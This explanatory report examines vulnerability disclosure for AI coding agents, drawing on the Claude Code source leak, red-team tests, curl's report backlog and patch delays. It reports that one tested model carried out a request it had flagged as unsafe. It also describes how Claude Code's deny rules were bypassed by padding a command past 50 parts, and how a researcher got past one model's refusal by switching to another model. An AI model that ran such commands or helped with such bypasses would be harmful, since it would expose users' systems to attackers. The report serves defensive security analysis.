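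The testers acted as ordinary users of the second product, which let people build their own chatbots and give them tools. The platform was designed to let users run Python code on its servers, but it did little to contain that code. The testers found security certificates, internal addresses and data from earlier sessions that could have belonged to someone else. The model identified one of their requests as potentially unsafe but still carried it out. A debugging feature also let users run code without involving the model.

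Eykholt and colleagues then asked the developers what protections they had put in place beforehand. The bug-fixing assistant's team treated tagging a report as consent to anything the agent did next. The team also relied on the allowlist and on cloud infrastructure that had hosted ordinary applications without trouble. The infrastructure's monitoring didn't flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

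Eykholt and colleagues reported that having the assistant's source code sped up the testers' analysis but wasn't necessary. They thought a determined attacker could learn much the same by using the assistant and watching its responses. The assistant made this easier by posting detailed replies even when an attack failed, and attackers could practise on their own projects. Nobody measured how much time the source code saved, so the test suggests that Anderson's λ was above 1 but doesn't show by how much.

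These two tests show that closed development and formal review don't reliably prevent even basic flaws, but they are too few to establish how common such flaws are in closed agents.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a debugging file that linked the compressed program to its original source. Within hours, the researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted a link to it. People soon reconstructed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). The leak did not include the model's weights.

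This is close to a natural experiment, because the same program went from closed to readable in a day. But Claude Code had never been completely hidden, because it runs on users' own machines and outsiders could reverse-engineer it. The security company Cymulate found flaws that way in 2025, with help from the Claude model. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) mentions that other developers had also reverse-engineered the program, and that Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice. The leak made the code much easier to read and spared people the work of reconstructing it.

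Two security companies soon reported flaws. One flaw involved deny rules, which list commands that the user has forbidden Claude Code to run. When Claude Code joins several commands into one, it normally checks each part against these rules. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reports that when a command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code skipped the individual checks and asked the user whether to proceed, without mentioning that a rule forbade one of the parts.

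In Adversa AI's demonstration, Claude Code refused to run a forbidden command when it was submitted alone but offered to run it when it followed 50 commands that did nothing. An attacker could publish a project whose instructions contained a long series of plausible build steps, with a forbidden command near the end. The user would still have to agree, although Adversa AI warns that some automated set-ups approve such requests without a person. Claude itself refused some of the more obviously malicious commands during testing. Adversa AI sells security services, and it calls the flaw critical in its headline but rates it high in its summary.

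According to a comment in the leaked code, the programmers set the limit because checking very long commands had frozen the interface. They assumed that no legitimate user would join so many commands together, and hadn't allowed for a model that writes long commands on an attacker's instructions. Anthropic had a newer version of the checking code that applied the deny rules first, but had not enabled it in the public release.

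A tester could have found this flaw without the source, because Claude Code displayed a message that the command had too many parts to check. But the tester would have needed the source to see that Anthropic had already written a safer version. This supports Wheeler's point that source code is especially useful to people who want to repair a program.

Adversa AI used the leaked code to find the flaw within hours of the leak. It published its report on 2 April but did not say when it had told Anthropic. The date of the repair is unclear. On 4 April, Adversa AI added that version 2.1.90 seemed to have fixed the problem. But Anthropic's *Changelog* dates that version to 1 April, the day before the report, and the line that Adversa AI quotes is about PowerShell, a command shell used mainly on Windows. The flaw was in the code for Bash, a different shell.

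Version 2.1.98, released on 9 April, fixed several problems with Bash permissions. One was that Claude Code asked for permission instead of enforcing a deny rule when a command combined certain parts. This resembles the flaw Adversa AI found, but the entry doesn't mention a limit of 50. The fix for Adversa AI's finding may therefore have come one day after the leak, nine days after it, or later.

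The other company, Phoenix Security, began work on the evening of the leak. Its automated analysis produced more than 100 possible problems. The company narrowed these to eight with the help of AI models, and then to three confirmed flaws. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) traces all three to the same mistake. Claude Code inserted text from a setting or file name into a shell command without first making the text safe, so an attacker who controlled that text could add their own commands.

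Phoenix Security reported the flaws to Anthropic on 31 March. On 3 April Anthropic closed two of the reports as "Informative". It argued that one attack relied on a setting that only someone already able to run code could control, and that the feature behind the other worked as intended. Phoenix Security replied with eight ways an attacker could control the setting without running code first. It also showed that the feature was still exploitable in version 2.1.91.

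VulnCheck, a security company, assigned the remaining flaw its CVE number instead of Anthropic doing so. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026) is tagged "disputed". Even so, Anthropic fixed a command injection flaw on 10 April and hardened another feature against the same kind of attack on 15 April. These changes affect components that Phoenix Security had named, including one from a report that Anthropic had closed. If they are the same flaws, the repairs took 10 and 15 days.

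### Advisories before and after the leak

If the leaked source code had helped people find many hidden flaws, Claude Code's advisories should have become more frequent after March, and at first sight they did. The stack.watch list *Anthropic Claude Code* has 21 published vulnerabilities from 24 June 2025 until the leak, or one every 13 days, and eight more from then until 13 May 2026, or one every five days.

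The leak could have led to at most three of those eight entries, the ones from Phoenix Security. Another three are for flaws that Anthropic had fixed in versions older than the leaked one, so nobody could have discovered them by reading the leaked code. The last two are for flaws in Claude Desktop, a related application. Without Phoenix Security's entries and the two for Claude Desktop, the list grew by one entry every two weeks, about the same rate as before. Adversa AI's flaw, the most widely reported discovery from the leak, isn't on the list.

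Advisories can also lag far behind discoveries. Two of Claude Code's flaws were fixed in the same version, 1.0.111, but one became public on 3 October 2025 and the other on 3 February 2026. Anthropic therefore waited at least four months after fixing the second flaw before announcing it. Some flaws found with the leaked code in April could have appeared as advisories in August or later.

Two more advisories came out on 29 June, both for flaws in the leaked version. One flaw let a malicious project escape the sandbox that confines Claude Code's commands on a Mac, according to vuln.today's *Claude Code*. The other let one user of a shared computer exploit the command that copies Claude's replies. GitLab credits an outside researcher on HackerOne with finding the second flaw, but it is unclear from the notice whether the researcher used the leaked source.

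By November 2026, RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* listed 34 CVE entries for Claude Code. If it counts entries the same way as stack.watch, only 13 came out in the seven or more months after the leak, compared with 21 in the nine months before. None of the 34 was in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

The leak led to at least four reported flaws within three days but no lasting rise in advisories, perhaps partly because people had already found many of the easier flaws without the source. Outsiders on HackerOne had reported some. GitLab credits one with reporting a flaw from August 2025 that let Claude Code send a file's contents over the network without asking. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) credits another with reporting the last flaw that Anthropic announced before the leak, which let a malicious project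 bypass the prompt asking whether to trust it.

The leak also differed from open development because it exposed a single version, which Anthropic soon replaced, and outsiders couldn't follow later changes or contribute repairs. The publicity may have led Anthropic's own staff to search the permission code more thoroughly, an effect the advisories don't capture. The many Bash repairs in April would fit that, but Anthropic doesn't give its reasons for them.

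### Similar mistakes in open and closed agents

The flaws are easier to compare by kind than by number. OpenClaw, Claude Code and the bug-fixing assistant that IBM tested each have a check between the model and the shell, and attackers could get past these checks in similar ways.

| Weakness | OpenClaw (open) | Claude Code (closed) | Bug-fixing assistant (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted program starts a forbidden one | BusyBox and `sort` | `find` | `find` and `sed` |
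| The check and the shell interpret a command differently | A line break inside quoted text | Special syntax in the zsh shell | A banned command attached to a permitted one |
| A symbolic link leads to a forbidden file | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Code escapes the area meant to contain it | Unchecked container settings | An unprotected settings file | A container with access to other projects |

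Like OpenClaw's developers, developers of closed agents repaired related flaws one at a time. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a fix for a flaw that let Claude Code bypass a deny rule by reaching the forbidden file through a symbolic link. In February 2026, it announced a fix for almost the same problem in a later version. Anthropic evidently still found it difficult to predict what a command will do, even though it kept its code private.

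Between 31 January and mid-May 2026, however, OpenClaw published 602 advisories, while stack.watch lists 16 for Claude Code, a ratio of nearly 38 to one. Some of the gap must come from differences between the programs. About a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories concerned its messaging adapters, and OpenClaw was a younger project without a large company behind it.

Codex, OpenAI's open coding agent, would be a better match for Claude Code. But comparing their advisories would be fair only if OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same kinds of flaw, and the Claude Code record shows how much the comparison depends on which kinds a company announces.

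### Flaws that never reach the count

Anthropic mentions many security fixes only in its release notes. Version 2.1.98 closed at least six gaps in Claude Code's permission checks. The most serious could let a disguised option run an attacker's code without the user's approval. No advisory on stack.watch's list (through mid-May) or vuln.today's (through the end of June) gives 2.1.98 as the fixed version. OpenClaw published advisories for comparable gaps.

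This continued after April. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, counted nine security-related changes in a single release on 18 July. One made Claude Code ask for approval before running any command longer than 10,000 characters. For comparison, nine is more than a quarter of the number of CVE entries Claude Code had by November. Some of the changes may have been precautions against attacks that would never have worked, so they don't amount to nine missing advisories. But a researcher who counts only advisories would miss any that fixed real vulnerabilities.

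Anyone can at least read Claude Code's release notes and compare one version with the next. But both products IBM tested ran on their operators' servers, where an operator can change the code without customers installing anything. Customers have no versions to compare and may never learn that there was a flaw. Eykholt and colleagues don't name the products, so customers can't tell from the published results whether they were at risk.

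A company can also decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. Anthropic closed two of Phoenix Security's three reports, yet all three flaws have CVE numbers. Without those three CVEs, Claude Code's count for the six weeks after the leak would have been five instead of eight. Even a flaw the company accepts as real may get no advisory, as happened with the two Tal found in Cloudflare's software.

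The number of advisories is roughly the number of flaws, multiplied by the share that people find and the share of those that the developer announces. Schryen's comparison of ordinary software could not separate the number of flaws from the share found, and with closed agents the share announced is also very uncertain. This table uses invented agents to show how that affects the number of advisories.

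| Agent | Flaws | Share found | Share of those announced | Advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 60% | 90% | 54 |
| Closed, poorly reviewed | 300 | 30% | 10% | 9 |
| Closed, carefully written | 20 | 50% | 90% | 9 |

The open agent has six times as many advisories as either closed agent. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell the closed agents apart, although one still has 210 undiscovered flaws and the other has 10.

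## Whether maintainers can keep up with the reports

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it. Maintainers first have to triage each report to decide whether it describes a real vulnerability and how urgent it is. AI has made searching for flaws far cheaper than triaging them. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before any repairs.

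Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. These are the figures for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a release | 629 |

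Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some of the reports were only days old, so that share will probably rise. It may never get close to 100%, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without having outside firms check them, and some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic is short of reviewers too. It says human checking limits the programme, and the outside firms have confirmed many flaws that maintainers haven't heard about yet.

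### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

Suppose a team can triage an average of 1.25 reports a day and receives an average of one. The team has 20% of its time to spare, but reports still have to wait because several sometimes arrive together. If arrivals and triage times both vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its triage as 1/(*c* − *r*), where *c* is the number of reports the team can triage in a day and *r* is the number that arrive. For this team, the average is 1/(1.25 − 1), or four days.

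| Reports per day | Average time to the end of triage | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 days | 1 |
| 1.0 | 4 days | 4 |
| 1.2 | 20 days | 24 |
| 1.5 | Grows without limit | Grows by about 91 a year |

For a team that can triage 1.25 reports a day, going from 1 report a day to 1.2 makes the average wait five times as long, because the team has only 4% of its time left to catch up after a busy spell. Above 1.25 reports a day, it never catches up. At 1.2 reports a day, raising the team's capacity to 1.5 would cut the average wait from 20 days to about three.

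In the race model of attackers and defenders, the fix delay stayed at three months however quickly people found flaws. But when reports queue for maintainers, faster discovery makes the delay longer. Opening an agent's development could therefore speed up discovery but lengthen the wait for a fix, unless it also attracts people who help with triage and fixes.

The average wait matters less if the team deals with the worst flaws first. If 5% of the 1.2 daily reports describe severe flaws and the team stops other work to handle them, those reports take less than a day on average, and almost all of the delay falls on the minor ones. But this works only if the team can recognise a severe report without spending hours on it.

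### Accurate reports overwhelm curl

Stenberg founded curl, an open-source tool and library for transferring data over networks, almost thirty years ago. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its security team has seven experienced maintainers, and Stenberg has published figures on their workload for years.

For more than six years, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports, about six a month, of which 15.4% proved to be vulnerabilities. During 2025, people began sending in many false reports written by language models. In his slides, Stenberg describes one that attributed an invented crash to a function that didn't exist and included a fake debugging session as proof. In one week that December, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne and the team confirmed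 none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025.

The curl project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) soon called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not bring back the rewards.

From then on, most reports were accurate. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all reporters now used AI. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but it doesn't explain why so many good reports arrived. Maintainers of Linux, Firefox, Django and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, so better AI tools are a more likely cause.

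Accurate reports took more work than false ones. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. If the flaw is real, the team also has to write a patch, find out when the mistake was introduced, prepare an advisory and correspond with the finder. In the queue model, the arrival rate *r* rose while the team's capacity *c* fell.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Reports came in bursts. On 14 May, a public holiday, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024. The team had assessed most of them by the following Monday, according to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026. The model team, which receives one report a day and can handle 1.25, would have needed ten weeks to work off such a burst. Stenberg was by then spending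 almost all of his days on security reports and working longer hours than ever, so part of curl's capacity came from effort that he didn't expect to sustain.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. No emergency arose, and they caught up on features and documentation they had neglected. Stenberg expected a rush of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual. The break also left curl more exposed, because honest finders had to hold their reports until August while attackers could keep using the same AI tools. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts that preceded it, Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained from the pause, but that nobody knew yet.

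The team could still act quickly on a severe flaw. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and fixed the flaw along with 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

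Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and medium flaws on its public issue tracker, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit the minor flaws, but anyone can now help assess a report or check a fix before its release. This applies the many-eyes argument to triage. Each report still takes the same amount of work, so the change helps only if enough outsiders join in.

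In early November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five (11%), classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. Earlier in 2026, only about 43% of reports had described ordinary bugs. The scanner was therefore more likely than other reporters to find something wrong with the code, but it greatly overstated the danger. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scanner because the curl team had become stricter about what it called a vulnerability.

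Nearly all of curl's recent vulnerabilities have been of low or medium severity, so a late fix for one of them would do users little harm. So far, the reports have mostly harmed the maintainers, by taking up their time and damaging their health.

### Unpaid work and the xz backdoor

Curl at least has people who work on it full-time. Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, and its guide *Handling Your First GHSA* describes the people who triage reports and write fixes as mostly unpaid volunteers. The guide cites a count of 88,601 new CVEs by 29 October 2026, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

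Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* presents a survey in which 22% of maintainers had quit one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. Competing priorities and loss of interest were the most common reasons, followed by burnout. Thirty-eight percent said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey about AI of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. On average, respondents estimated that about a quarter of submitted code was low quality or AI-generated, rising to nearly a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of these large projects ranked burnout as their top concern, while those of smaller projects worried most about code quality. The "low quality or AI-generated" category includes good AI-written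 code as well as junk. The survey didn't cover security reports, but the people who handle them often have to review code submissions too.

Three-quarters of the maintainers in the survey used AI to help check submissions. People who used AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40%. A 40% saving on triage would raise the model team's capacity from 1.25 reports a day to about 2.1, and cut the 20-day wait to just over a day. But respondents said the savings were smaller on harder work, and judging an unfamiliar vulnerability is hard.

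Money could buy more capacity, but most projects receive little of it. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million, according to Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). GitHub offers selected projects $10,000 each, plus computing credits and three weeks of security training, according to its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. At the $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's example, $10,000 pays for about three and a half weeks of triage. Two companies that recently began sponsoring curl each give it $1,000 a month, which together pays for about 28 hours of triage a month at the same rate. Stenberg admits he envies projects whose disastrous flaws brought them attention and then funding.

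Attackers can also exploit a maintainer's exhaustion. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, compression software found on most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several people complained on its mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems. He gradually gave more authority to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan.

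In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a back door that let whoever held a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it the following month after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. The back door had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few servers in everyday use.

Many investigators suspect that the people who pressured Collin were Jia Tan's accomplices. Open development let Jia Tan earn Collin's trust, but it also let Freund trace the slow logins to their cause. Reading the repository alone wouldn't have revealed the whole attack, because Jia Tan had put the script that activated the back door only in the packaged release. A similar takeover of an agent framework could be worse, since the framework already runs commands and can reach its users' passwords.

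### Sending maintainers fixes instead of findings

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried to do triage for maintainers in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) explain in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that AI produced thousands of findings. After removing duplicates and checking the rest, the companies privately sent 99 reports to the maintainers of six open-source projects. Two of the projects are agent software. AutoGPT is a platform for building agents, and FastMCP helps programmers connect models to tools.

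A Microsoft security model searched the code, and GitHub's staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out how to fix it, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

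An ImageMagick maintainer who took part said an ordinary security report took 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand. At that rate, the 16 or 17 reports the average project received would have taken 8 to 17 hours. If the "thousands" of raw findings were 3,000, or 500 for each project, each project's maintainers would have needed 250 to 500 hours to read their share.

Other programmes also provide patches. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announced an initiative with the security company Trail of Bits, in which engineers check flaws reported by AI and help maintainers fix them. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 flaws reported across 72 codebases. Trail of Bits or others had written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 472.

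| Programme | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,055 | 23% |
| MDASH | 99 | 56% |

The order is consistent with the idea that checked reports and patches help, but this isn't a fair test of the three approaches. The programmes cover different projects and periods, and count a flaw as fixed at different stages. MDASH's six projects were also chosen from those in GitHub's security fund, so their maintainers had already received money and training. A better test would randomly assign projects to receive either raw findings or checked reports with patches.

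Trail of Bits' figures show that work now piles up before patches are written. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the existing patches, but two-thirds of the flaws had no patch yet. Expert time is also scarce in MDASH. If its team of seven researchers spent two days on each of the 680 projects Anthropic has contacted, the work would take more than five working years.

AI could write more of the patches, but somebody still has to review them. Segal and colleagues, who counted OpenClaw's advisories, examined 469 advisories whose fixes showed signs of an AI agent. They found no clear difference in review lag between these and other advisories from the same months. Undisclosed AI use may have hidden a difference, because about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation's survey never mention using AI. Still, the result is not evidence that AI-written fixes have already shortened the wait for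 review.

Patches written quickly can also be flawed. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the problem and write the fix. In the agent applications that Shen and colleagues studied, more than a quarter of the developers' fixes left the flaw exploitable. Whenever curl publishes fixes, people now use AI to search for mistakes in them and for similar flaws in nearby code. This catches incomplete fixes but also adds reports to the queue.

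The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a scheme that addresses both problems. Each AI finding comes with a separately reviewed draft patch. The scheme also ranks reports by urgency, based on how people use the software rather than the severity label alone. That ranking would have helped curl, whose scanner reports were mostly right about the bug but wrong about its importance.

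### From curl to agent frameworks

Projects other than curl are also flooded with reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) attributes part of the increase to OpenClaw, which lets almost anyone set up an agent that searches projects for flaws and submits reports by itself.

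OpenClaw's maintainers probably had a much larger queue than curl's. The project published about six advisories a day between the end of January and mid-April. If 15% of reports were valid, as at curl, it would have received about 40 reports a day. Reading them at the ImageMagick maintainer's pace would take 20 to 40 hours a day, or full-time work for three to five people. OpenClaw's flaws were easier to find than curl's, so more of the reports may have been valid. If half were valid, the reading would take 6 to 12 hours a day, not counting the time to write fixes.

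The severity of the flaws matters even more. Curl has published only three vulnerabilities since 2021 that it graded as highly severe, whereas most of the AI-package advisories in Costa's data had a high or critical score, though on a different scale. An agent project with mostly serious flaws gains much less from dealing with the worst ones first. It also can't safely discuss most of its reports in public or stop accepting them for a month.

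Curl's thirty years of improvements may have one disadvantage, since the remaining flaws are obscure and take a long time to judge. A missing permission check in a young agent framework may take minutes to confirm and be as easy to fix as most of the flaws Tal described. Maintainers can also remove many such flaws at once by correcting a shared design mistake, as OpenClaw's maintainers could have done with its 13 sender-identity flaws.

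Companies back several agent frameworks. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI can assign paid engineers to a growing queue of reports, which volunteers can't do. Stenberg's slides list large security updates from companies in the spring of 2026, including at least 52 fixes from Apple, up from 20, and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. These companies evidently fixed many more flaws than before, but the figures don't show how many reports were still waiting.

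A company can also keep its whole queue of reports private, so users of a closed agent can't tell whether it is growing. Curl's users can follow most of its queue on GitHub, and companies that depend on the project can see when it needs their help. Few have responded so far, and no new company signed up for paid support when curl stopped accepting reports in July but promised to keep supporting paying customers.

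## From a fix to public notice to updated installations

After maintainers write a fix, they still have to release it, tell users why it matters and wait for them to install it. Attackers can learn about the flaw at each stage. In an open project, they can also read the fix itself, sometimes before maintainers release it.

### Private reports, deadlines and silence

People who find a flaw usually report it to the maintainers in private, so that attackers don't hear of it before a fix exists. Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps quiet until an agreed date. This embargo also gives others who ship the software, such as Linux distributions, time to prepare their own updates. But each person who joins the embargo could also leak the flaw.

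An embargo with no end would let a developer postpone the repair forever. Many researchers therefore set a deadline, most often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the norm. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that publication makes vendors release patches sooner, which suggests that this pressure works.

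Some people who find a flaw publish it immediately. This makes most sense when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly hurts the victims, who could switch off the faulty feature if they knew about it. Developers can also fix a flaw silently, as closed vendors sometimes do. This gives attackers less of a hint, but it also gives users no reason to update quickly. Silence works less well in an open project because anyone can see the changes.

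### A fix that everyone can read

A flaw in Cohttp, an open-source library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, shows how this happens. A web server usually offers files from one folder. In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", so the server has to deal with any `..` before it looks for the file. A slash in a web address can also be written as `%2f`. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), Cohttp dealt with any `..` before decoding `%2f`.

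An attacker could therefore ask for `/static/..%2f..%2f..%2fetc/passwd`. During the clean-up, Cohttp treated everything from the first `..` to `etc` as a single folder name and left it unchanged. It then decoded each `%2f` into a slash and followed the path out of the permitted folder to the computer's list of user accounts.

A researcher reported the flaw privately on 11 August 2026. The proposed fix appeared on GitHub on 14 August. The maintainers released the fixed version on 20 August and asked users to upgrade as soon as possible in their notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*. For those six days, anyone could study the fix, but users had no release to install. The CVE entry followed on 29 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026). Even then, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* listed every version supplied by this Linux distribution as vulnerable. People who relied on Debian's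 packages were therefore exposed for at least 15 days after the fix became public.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped handle a flaw of this kind, thinks a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two are reasonable in normal times. In this case, though, his website began receiving requests with encoded slashes about ten minutes after the patch became public, according to his account quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). He concluded that automated watchers were following public repositories. The timing could be a coincidence, because scanners have sent requests like these to web servers for years.

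Maintainers can avoid the gap by preparing a fix in a private copy of the repository, which GitHub offers for this purpose, and publishing it together with the release. Fewer people can then check the fix, which matters because Shen and colleagues found that fixes for agent applications are often incomplete.

Sometimes the fix never reaches a release. Developers usually work on a project's main branch and copy important repairs into the versions people use, a process called backporting. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for repairs that maintainers had made on the main branch but forgotten to backport. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he reported thousands of results, including serious cases in popular projects. Many of the changes were easy to find because they named the related security advisory. He blames manual procedures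 in small teams that would rather work on features. Without the backport, even users who always install the latest release remain vulnerable, and attackers can read a description of the flaw.

### One OpenClaw flaw from fix to CVE

OpenClaw can tell the model who its owner is without revealing the owner's real account ID, by replacing the ID with a hash, a scrambled version computed with a secret key. Before version 2026.2.22, if the user chose this option but set no key, OpenClaw used its gateway password as the key. The prompts containing the hash go to whichever company runs the model, so someone who could read them there could try to work out the password and take over the gateway.

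GCVE's *CVE-2026-32897* (2026), a copy of the official record with its history, gives 23 February as the date the flaw became public. The security company VulnCheck reserved a CVE number three weeks later, on 16 March, and published the entry on 21 March, 26 days after the flaw became public. By then, attackers had long been able to read the fix in OpenClaw's repository.

The delay did not harm users who installed the February version. It mattered more to organisations whose security software searches for known CVE numbers, because that software had no entry to match for almost four weeks. The danger was small. VulnCheck rated the flaw low under one version of the scoring system and medium under a newer one. NIST rated it medium, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 23 March.

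Delays like this can also mislead researchers. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent frameworks, describes 18 to 21 March as the peak of OpenClaw's security disclosures because a public tracker added nine entries in those four days. But OpenClaw had published 150 advisories in the last twelve days of February, a far higher rate. The entry for the gateway password came out on 21 March. If other entries were similarly delayed, the March increase came partly from flaws that OpenClaw had already fixed.

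The surge in AI-assisted reports has slowed such paperwork. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He found something worth fixing in about three-quarters of the recent ones. In a comment that Willison also quotes, he says GitHub used to give him a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number.

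An advisory can also be wrong about the fix. For *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected 1,738 advisories for packages that run on Node.js, the platform OpenClaw uses. They built working attacks on 965 of the packages and tried them on the repaired versions. In two packages, the latest release was still exploitable although the advisory listed it as patched. That is reassuringly few, but only 65.4% of the advisories named a patched version, and a repair that stops one test attack may not stop a variation of it.

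### Waiting for users to update

CVE entries don't show how many people still run an old version. Developers who build on other people's software can hold up a fix for months, even if their own users update promptly. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines five products that isolate AI-written code from the rest of a computer. Each product depends on an isolation engine, often made by someone else. When developers of these engines took part in a coordinated disclosure, they typically had a fix ready on the day of the announcement. The products then took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt newer engines.

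In May 2026, one of them, arrakis, was still using an engine version that its developers had chosen in February 2025. Another, E2B, had not changed the default engine of its self-hosted edition for 399 days. Customers of E2B's cloud service couldn't tell which version they were using. An old engine isn't necessarily vulnerable, but a user who trusts the sandbox to contain a misbehaving agent has little way to know whether it is.

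A simple model shows why the speed of updates matters more as attackers get faster. Suppose users install a fix after random delays that follow the exponential pattern from the lifetime studies. If the average delay is *u* days and attacks begin *t* days after the fix is released, the share of installations still vulnerable then is e^(−*t*/*u*).

| Average time to update | Vulnerable if attacks begin after 14 days | Vulnerable if attacks begin after 1 day |
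|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Almost none | 2% |
| 2 days | 0.1% | 61% |
| 10 days | 25% | 90% |
| 60 days | 79% | 98% |

Faster attacks make the biggest difference to fairly diligent users. Someone who usually updates within a couple of days was almost safe when attackers needed two weeks, but probably isn't if they need only one day. Users who take two months were already mostly exposed.

Attackers have already targeted installations of agent software. Callahan (2026), in *30 Days of Agent CVEs*, an apparently machine-written news article, reports that the security company Sysdig saw attackers exploiting a flaw in Langflow from 25 June 2026 that let one user run another user's workflows. The attackers combined it with a second flaw to steal passwords for AI services and cloud accounts. CISA added the first flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 7 July, twelve days after the attacks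 began. Callahan adds that people who self-host these frameworks have to install updates themselves.

### Exploits from a rumour

In a post on 23 August 2026, Madhavapeddy (2026) argued that even a quick release may come too late. In his experience, AI agents can build an exploit from just a rumour of a bug, so "the fix is less important than the knowledge of its existence". He tested this by having his agents look for a flaw that he knew about only roughly, and they found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused to help, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that one model's refusal does little to protect an embargo when another model will help.

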